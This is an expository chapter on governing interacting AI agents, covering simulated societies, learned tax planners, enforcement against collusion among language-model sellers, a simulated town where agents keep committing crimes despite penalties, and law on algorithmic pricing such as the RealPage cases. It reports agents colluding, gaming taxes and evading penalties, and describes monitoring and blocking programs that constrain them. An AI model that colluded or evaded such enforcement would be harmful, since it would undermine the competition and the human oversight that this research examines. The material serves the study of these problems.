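Simulated societies would be more useful to a city or a company if their members reacted as people do. The best evidence for them comes from surveys. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park and colleagues (2024) interviewed more than 1,000 Americans for two hours each and gave the transcripts to a language model. The resulting agents predicted participants' answers to a standard social survey 85% as accurately as the participants reproduced their own answers two weeks later.

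Predicting how a group will respond to a new rule is harder than predicting what someone will say in a survey, and there is less support for the idea that models interact as people do. Tewolde and colleagues found that models cooperated less when they knew only a partner's reputation than when they played the same partner repeatedly. They contrast this with an earlier experiment, in which people tended to give more in the reputation setting. In the naming game, the committed minority needed to overturn a convention was much smaller for some models than for people, and much larger for others.

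A simulated population can reveal ways a policy might fail, such as a loophole nobody had noticed. It is much less reliable for estimating how many real people would use the loophole.

### A planner that learns taxes

The road toll and the difference reward both depended on calculating how much delay each car caused. A government setting an income tax can't calculate as easily how people will respond. One option is to let a program learn the tax by trial and error while simulated workers learn to adjust to it.

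The best-known attempt is *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2020). Workers with different skills gathered wood and stone, traded them and built houses for money. At the start of each tax year, a planner set the rate for each income bracket, and the program shared the revenue equally. The workers' rewards rose with income and fell with effort. The planner's reward was total production multiplied by a measure of equality.

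The difficulty is that the planner is one more learner in the Markov game. Suppose workers who have adjusted to a tax rate $t$ earn $100(1-t)$ coins a year, because higher taxes make extra work less worthwhile. The revenue is then $100t(1-t)$:

| Tax rate | Revenue before workers adjust from 30% | Revenue after they adjust |
|---|---|---|
| **30%** | 21 | 21 |
| **50%** | 35 | 25 |
| **60%** | 42 | 24 |
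| **90%** | 63 | 9 |

A planner that learned from the first few days after each change would keep raising the tax rate, although revenue is highest at 50%. Switchback tests have the same carryover problem. The planner learns slowly if it waits for the workers to settle, but they never settle if it changes rates too often. Zheng and colleagues dealt with this by first training the workers without taxes and then introducing taxes gradually.

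Some workers also learned to avoid tax by alternating between high-income and low-income years. This lowers their tax when the rate falls as income rises. Suppose the tax is 50% on the first 100 coins and 10% on anything above. A worker who earns 100 coins in each of two years pays 100 in total, while one who earns nothing in the first year and 200 in the second pays 60. If the two rates were swapped, the steady worker would pay 20 and the other 60, so alternating would raise the tax. A planner that learns alongside the workers can respond to such tactics, but a formula that assumes steady incomes can't.

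Even with this avoidance, the learned tax scored 16% higher than the best alternative on the planner's combined measure. The alternatives included a well-known formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez. When real people played a simplified version of the game online, the learned tax did only about as well as Saez's formula on that measure, but better on another that gave more weight to the poor.

Newer versions use language models. *LLM Economist* (Karten and colleagues, 2025) gave up to 100 simulated workers backgrounds based on US census statistics and used a language model to propose the tax brackets. It reports higher welfare than under Saez's formula. These workers' reactions reflect more knowledge of tax than the house-builders' did, but they still come from a model and may not match real people's.

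### Guiding one agent

Changing every agent's reward takes a lot of work, and is often impossible when the agents have different owners. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Principle of Targeted Intervention for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, ask whether guiding only one agent is enough. Their example is a busy motorway junction, where nobody could instruct every car at once, but a single car told to slow down or give way might set a pattern for the rest.

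The method suits teams that share a goal but could reach it in several equally good ways. For example, two robots that meet in a warehouse aisle can both keep left or both keep right, but each has to guess what the other will do. If an extra module steers one robot to the left, the other can learn to do the same. The module guides only the targeted robot, and it learns from the team's main reward plus a second reward for the preferred outcome. Liu and colleagues tested the method on simulated particles and on Hanabi, a cooperative card game, and report that it worked.

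Guiding one agent can determine which equilibrium a group reaches, but it doesn't remove a conflict of interest. If someone fixed one of the two thermostats at the normal rate, the other would still draw extra heat. The selfish cars in Ingolstadt did well when only a tenth of the automated cars had the social reward. Anyone who can control an influential agent can also use this method, including an outsider, much as the committed agents in the naming game steered their group.

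### Written rules and enforced rules

The easiest way to steer language-model agents is to write a rule in their instructions. *Institutional AI* compares this with enforcement in a simulated market where two sellers decide how much of several products to make. The sellers can collude by specialising in different products, so that each faces little competition.

The experiment had three versions. In the first, the sellers had no rule. In the second, their written instructions banned collusion. The third used a public document that listed the permitted conduct, the penalties for breaking the rules and the ways to regain good standing. One program looked for signs of collusion in the market's public results, and another applied the listed penalties and logged them. Neither program changed the sellers' decisions directly.

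Each version had 90 runs, spread over six pairings of models. Severe collusion occurred in 45 runs (50%) without a rule and in 5 (5.6%) with enforcement. Average severity fell from 3.1 to 1.8. The written ban brought no reliable improvement. The size of the effect and the number of runs make this good evidence that enforcement can work in such a market. However, the measures detect specialisation and concentration, so they could miss two sellers that both cut production of everything to raise prices.

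Penalties worked much less well in the town built by Hyland-Wood and colleagues. In one study, the median time between a penalty and the same agent's next crime was one hour of simulated time. Anchor, the agent told to create conflict, received 54 of the 57 penalties and kept committing crimes. This doesn't show that agents ignore penalties in general, because crime still brought a net gain. The researchers estimated that an agent gained 80 points of influence from an act of intimidation and lost 210 if a report was proven. Victims or witnesses reported only about a third of crimes, so the expected loss was about 69 points even if every report was proven. Intimidation would lose an agent influence on average only if more than 38% of acts led to a penalty.

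Blocking crimes before they happened was far more effective. When the program refused every tool call that would have committed a crime, no crimes occurred in eight runs, although agents tried 124 times. The design guarantees this result, but only for acts listed as crimes. In a version that allowed a limited number of crimes, agents in one run used up their allowance for intimidation and turned to punching. Blocking crime also did not guarantee a healthy town. In one of the eight runs, seven of the ten agents died from lack of energy.

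How well blocking works also depends on who runs the program. In a final study, the agents belonged to three organisations, one of which hosted the town. When the host cheated, it let 71 crimes by its own agents through and upheld all 55 of its false accusations against others. Hyland-Wood and colleagues then replaced the host with a system of their own design, in which an action took effect only if every other organisation's computer accepted it, and the same cheating achieved nothing. But this system also lets each organisation veto its rivals' legitimate actions, and the study didn't test what happens when one does.

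## Law, documentation and responsibility

The program that blocked crimes in the simulated town had authority over every agent. In real markets and on real roads, that authority has to come from law. Most liability rules depend on finding either a person or company at fault or an agreement between several. Interacting agents can cause harm without either, because each system may do exactly what its owner intended.

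Suppose a fishery sues one of the 50 farms whose irrigation agents together overdraw the river. The fishery normally has to show that the farm did something wrong and that the damage would not have happened without it. But the farm kept to its limit of 100 litres a minute, and if it had pumped nothing, the other 49 would still have taken 4,900 litres, far above the safe 3,000. Every farm has the same defence. Courts can relax the second requirement by asking whether each farm contributed substantially to the damage, but they usually still require that each one broke some duty.

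The fishery may also have to show that the farm could have foreseen the damage. Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025), in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, define emergent behaviour as system behaviour that nobody can deduce from the individual components. A developer who had tested one component carefully could argue that harm from emergent behaviour was unforeseeable. This defence gets weaker as evidence of such behaviour grows, since a company that sells pricing software can hardly claim that it could not foresee other pricing software reacting to its own.

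### Why tacit price matching is lawful

Courts and legislators have gone furthest on pricing. In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 bans contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. A seller that matches a rival's price has made no contract by doing so. The Supreme Court has held since 1954 that parallel behaviour alone doesn't prove a conspiracy, and in 1993 it described tacit collusion as "not in itself unlawful".

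The rule exists partly because a court would struggle to write a remedy. It can order two petrol stations to stop discussing prices, but it can't sensibly order one to ignore the other's posted prices, because that would also stop that station from responding to a price cut.

Sellers who agree to fix prices are not protected from the law by using software to do it. In 2015 an American who sold posters on Amazon admitted that he had fixed prices with rivals and written code to carry out the agreement. The simulated Q-learners are different because their owners agreed on nothing and the programs exchanged no messages.

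In 2018 the economist Joseph Harrington proposed making it illegal to use pricing software that rewards rivals for high prices and punishes price cuts, whether or not anyone had agreed to it. Investigators can run a program under test conditions, which they can't do with a manager's intentions. But the test would have to be reliable, and researchers still disagree about what to infer from how programs respond to a forced price cut. A harmless program that always matches the cheapest rival would also lower its price.

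### Shared software and the RealPage cases

The large American cases concern landlords who used the same software. RealPage is the country's largest provider of programs that recommend rents for apartment buildings. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), RealPage collected landlords' private data, including new leases, renewal offers and expected occupancy, and used them to recommend rents to competing landlords. The government alleged that landlords had unlawfully agreed to share this information, and had agreed to align their pricing by adopting software designed to do so. Its theory didn't depend on a secret meeting of landlords, because each landlord had a separate contract with RealPage, but it also alleged that landlords had discussed pricing at RealPage's events.

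The settlement sets separate rules for using a model and for training it. When the software recommends a rent, it may generally use only the landlord's own private data and public information. For training, other landlords' data must be at least 12 months old and must not come from active leases. The training rule is needed because a model can learn competitors' rents during training and reproduce them later without receiving their data again. RealPage's existing models also can't use a geographic variable narrower than a state, which makes it harder for them to learn how one local market behaves.

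Other terms deal with features that push rents up. Any limit on price rises must equal the limit on price cuts, and each landlord must set these limits individually. If a program could raise a rent by 5% a week but lower it by only 2%, a rent of 2,000 dollars would stand at 2,058 after one maximum rise and one maximum cut. With a limit of 5% both ways, it could return to 2,000. RealPage must also let landlords reject its recommendations, and a monitor will check compliance for three years.

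A federal judge in North Carolina approved the Justice Department's antitrust settlement with RealPage in May 2026 (Dixon, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*, 2026). RealPage admits no wrongdoing, according to WSOC-TV, and pays no financial penalty, according to Real Estate News (*RealPage, DOJ reach settlement in antitrust lawsuit*, 2025).

*Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026) reports that in October 2026 a Tennessee court approved settlements worth nearly 360 million dollars between renters and the companies they had sued. Those companies also deny wrongdoing. Nine states are still suing RealPage, and a court refused to dismiss their case around the start of October, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Announces Court Win in Continuing Antitrust Lawsuit Against RealPage* (2026). The District of Columbia's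 case was due for trial in March 2027, but Law360's *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed* reports that the judge has cancelled that date. The litigation has changed how the software works and cost its users a great deal of money, but no trial has yet decided whether they broke the law.

The pooling of private data matters a good deal to these claims. In August 2025 a federal appeals court rejected a case against hotels on the Las Vegas Strip that had licensed the same pricing software. The guests who sued didn't allege that the software shared one hotel's confidential information with another, and the hotels were free to ignore its recommendations. RealPage's settlement also doesn't restrict the use of public data. If every landlord had a separate agent that learned only from advertised rents, as the simulated sellers learned from each other's prices, the settlement's restrictions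 on data would not affect those agents.

### California bans coercion, New York bans the tool

California's AB 325, in force since January 2026, applies to all industries. It covers any "common pricing algorithm", meaning a method that two or more people use and that draws on competitors' data to influence prices. The law bans using or distributing one as part of an agreement to restrain trade, and bans coercing another person into adopting the price it recommends. The ban on coercion goes further than the older law because it doesn't require an agreement between competitors. AB 325 also makes it easier to start a case, because a plaintiff must show that an agreement is plausible but doesn't have to plead facts that tend to rule out independent decisions. The law doesn't cover two shops that each train their own agent, because they share no algorithm.

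New York went further than the federal settlement, but only for housing. Since 15 December 2025, its law has barred landlords from setting rents with software that pools information from several owners, according to Bloomberg Government's *NY Algorithmic Rent Pricing Ban Goes Into Effect Under New Law* (2025). CRE Daily's *Rent Pricing Lawsuit Faces New York Challenge* reports that the law, unlike the settlement, covers any type of pooled data. A company therefore could not comply by switching to public data.

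RealPage sued before the law took effect. Its *Memorandum of Law in Support of Its Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025) calls the law a "Rent Advice Statute" and describes the software's output as advice, which would make the output constitutionally protected speech. According to May's *RealPage rent-setting ban challenge could erode antitrust laws, New York AG says* (2026), New York's attorney general replied that this argument would weaken enforcement of competition law. By the end of September 2026, a federal judge had blocked the law while the case proceeds. Law360's *RealPage Wins Injunction Against NY Rent Software Law* reports that the judge thought RealPage only "marginally" likely to win on free speech. The state has asked the court to reconsider, so the law's future is very uncertain.

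A milder New York law has done better in court so far. It requires sellers that set individual prices from personal data to display the sentence "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data." A federal court upheld this requirement against a free-speech challenge by the National Retail Federation, a trade association. In its appeal, NRF (2026) argues that the court applied the wrong legal test. Customers would learn little about collusion from the notice, since sellers can collude to charge everyone the same inflated price.

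### The European position

EU law bans agreements between competitors and also "concerted practices", in which companies knowingly cooperate instead of competing, without a formal deal. A concerted practice still requires some contact between the companies. Companies may adapt to what they see competitors doing, and parallel prices prove a concerted practice only if nothing else plausibly explains them.

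Companies can make contact through a shared platform. In the Eturas case of 2016, the administrator of a Lithuanian travel-booking system sent participating agencies a message about a cap on discounts and then built the cap into the software. The EU's highest court held that agencies that knew of the message could be presumed to have taken part in the coordination unless they distanced themselves from it, for example by objecting. Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines, a company is responsible for its pricing algorithm much as it is for an employee. A company therefore cannot blame the software for an unlawful practice, but this does not make independent learning unlawful.

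Since 2023, Germany's competition authority has been able to investigate an industry and order changes if it finds a serious and lasting failure of competition. It does not have to prove fault or an agreement. In principle, it could act against high petrol prices without first settling whether the stations' software had colluded, learned or copied a fixed rule, though it would still have to find a remedy that works.

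### What designers would have to show

Competition law usually acts after prices have risen, but the demands Gilbert and colleagues make of multi-agent designers would apply before release. They want designers to limit spillovers such as disrupted trading, congested roads and harmful information spreading across social media.

Limiting each firm's losses can spread a crash. Suppose 50 trading firms each program their agents to sell everything after losing a million dollars. Each firm has limited its own risk, but if a fall in prices brings ten firms to their limit, their sales push prices down further and may bring the other 40 to theirs. Only someone who can see all 50 firms could check for this.

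Designers would also have to tell regulators the number and types of simulated environments they used in training, and the range of situations those environments covered. For a pricing agent, the disclosure should include the rivals it trained with, since the re-matching tests suggest that a colluding agent can look competitive when matched with new ones.

### Reward Reports

*Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2023), by several of the same researchers, sets out a format for recording all this. Existing formats such as model cards describe a model at one moment. Gilbert and colleagues argue that a series of such snapshots would not be enough for a system whose effects change after release, because snapshots leave out why the designers chose an objective and what evidence would change their minds.

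A Reward Report has six parts:

- basic details of the system, its operator and its dates of use;
- the purpose of the system, what its reward measures, and what the operator monitors but does not reward;
- the people and agencies affected, and how they can contest a decision;
- the technical design, including where the data come from and how often the system retrains;
- the tests and the reasons for trusting them;
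- a maintenance plan.

The maintenance plan schedules updates and lists events that require an earlier one, such as a safety measure crossing a threshold. It also has a changelog of each revision and the reason for it. In their earlier white paper, Gilbert and colleagues wanted outsiders to be able to audit these design choices and challenge them in court.

The traffic-control example is best read as an illustration of how the format is meant to work, not as evidence about a real road. In the example, a learned controller recommends speeds to connected cars near an exit of Highway 24 in California. Its reward covers collisions, steady speeds and safe distances. The state transport department, Caltrans, meets officials from Berkeley and Oakland about every six weeks, and the model retrains after each meeting.

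| Date | Entry in the changelog |
|---|---|
| **October 2020** | First report, based on simulation only |
| **January 2021** | The controller goes into use |
| **February** | Results differ from the simulation, so the controlled stretch grows from 500 to 800 metres |
| **April** | The controller behaves oddly near diesel vehicles; officials start to monitor them but leave the reward unchanged |
| **May** | Far fewer diesel vehicles use the exit |
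| **June** | Residents of Emeryville complain of diesel vehicles on their streets; officials call an emergency meeting and set up a task force |

Documentation can help people find the cause of a harm, but someone still has to decide whose losses count. Earlier entries let the officials trace the complaints to the controller. The officials had recorded the first sign ten weeks before, but saw no reason to act because accidents and drivers' complaints had not increased. The harm also fell on a city that was not represented at the regular meetings.

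A Reward Report also covers only one system. If four video apps each filed one, every report might accurately describe a stable product, but a regulator would have to combine all four to discover that viewing would keep rising. The format includes a question about other parties that the system deals with, which would at least give the regulator a starting point.

Adoption of the format seems to have been slight, and no company or regulator appears to use it routinely. Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues wrote reports on a film recommender, a game-playing system and Meta's chatbot BlenderBot 3, the last with help from its designers. They also opened a public collection that others could add to.

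### Sorting systems by who governs them

The Australian government commissioned a broader guide, which appeared on 10 August 2026. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, who work at the Gradient Institute, cover agents built on large language models. They sort systems by how much common governance the agents share:

| Tier | Who governs the agents | Example |
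|---|---|---|
| **Singular** | One organisation governs them all | A company's own claims-processing agents |
| **Federated** | Several organisations, under rules they have agreed | Agents in a shared marketplace |
| **Open** | No central authority | Agents that deal with strangers on the internet |

The available controls depend on the tier. In the first tier, the organisation can change or restrict any agent itself. In the second, it needs the other members to accept and follow a shared framework. In the third, it can narrow what its own agent is allowed to do, but most other controls depend on collective action and public infrastructure, such as standards for identifying agents, which are still missing. Reid and colleagues advise organisations to work out their tier before deciding whether to deploy at all. They identify who could act on each risk and describe the gap where nobody can.

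This is more useful than a general call for responsibility, because it would stop a company from promising safety it has no power to provide. However, Reid and colleagues leave out cases in which people break the rules they have agreed to, which would exclude the cheating host in the simulated town. Reid and colleagues also make no policy recommendations, and the government has not committed to any. The federated tier fits pricing badly too, because competing sellers can't fix a harmful market by agreeing how their agents should set prices when that agreement could itself be illegal.

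### The EU AI Act and financial supervision

The EU's AI Act mostly places duties on the provider of each system, and the strictest duties apply to a list of high-risk uses. The list includes safety components in road traffic and electricity supply, but not ordinary price-setting. It also includes software that allocates work according to workers' behaviour, which could cover some ride-hailing dispatch systems.

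A few provisions deal directly with interaction. High-risk systems must be as resilient as possible to errors that arise from contact with people or other systems. If they keep learning while in use, their providers must limit feedback loops in which biased outputs become new inputs. Providers must also monitor their systems after release and, where relevant, analyse how they interact with other AI systems. These duties were to apply from August 2026, but the EU has moved to postpone them until December 2027 for most listed uses.

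Under separate rules, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce large-scale risks. The voluntary code of practice that the Commission published in July 2025 lists collusion, miscoordination and conflict with other AI systems among the possible sources of these risks.

Financial supervisors have gone further, largely because of events like the 2010 flash crash. EU rules require trading firms to test their algorithms, make sure the algorithms don't contribute to a disorderly market, and be able to cancel all their orders at once. Exchanges must be able to halt trading when prices move sharply. In the United States, trading in a share pauses for five minutes if its price stays at the edge of a set band for 15 seconds. The pause requires no finding of fault and works the same way whether learning agents, fixed rules or panic caused the price move. It limits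 the damage from a fast crash but doesn't correct a price that stays too high.

Supervisors are also considering how similar models could affect the whole financial system. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that such models could lead firms to take the same positions, and that trading agents might learn that market stress is profitable. In January 2026 a parliamentary committee called for stress tests designed for AI. The Bank already has a suitable method from an exercise that ended in 2024, in which it asked about 50 firms how they would respond to the same shock, told them the combined effect, and asked again. Repeating this with the firms' actual trading agents would test how those agents interact.

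### Objections to new duties

Disclosure costs money, and public disclosure can weaken competition. In 1993 the Danish competition authority began to publish the prices that concrete makers actually charged, to encourage competition. Within a year, prices rose 15% to 20%, probably because each maker could now see when another had undercut it. Public reports on how pricing agents work could similarly help rivals keep prices high. Companies could report confidentially to a regulator instead, but the regulator would need staff who can evaluate learning systems, and outsiders could not check the results.

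Broad bans can also remove useful coordination. The federal settlement lets a landlord with too little data of its own use figures from a building in another metropolitan area. The U.S. Department of Justice included this exception so that smaller and newer owners could still use the software. A ban on all pooling would remove that option. A rule that discouraged road agents from sharing information could prevent two cars from coordinating to clear a path for an ambulance.

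The RealPage cases partly support critics who argue that existing law is enough, since a statute from 1890 was sufficient to change a modern algorithm. New EU product liability rules will also treat software as a product from 9 December 2026. When courts judge whether software is defective, they must consider its ability to keep learning and the foreseeable effects of other products connected to it. If several companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can claim the full amount from any of them. But these rules cover injury, damaged property and lost data, so they wouldn't help a tenant who paid too much rent or a driver delayed by someone else's fleet.

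Competition law has a similar gap for agents that share neither software nor private data. If most high prices come from shared suppliers, the gap is small and existing tools can address the main problem. The study of German petrol stations could not determine whether they do, because it lacked data on who had supplied the software. A confidential register of pricing software and its suppliers would settle the question and cost much less than a full report on every agent.
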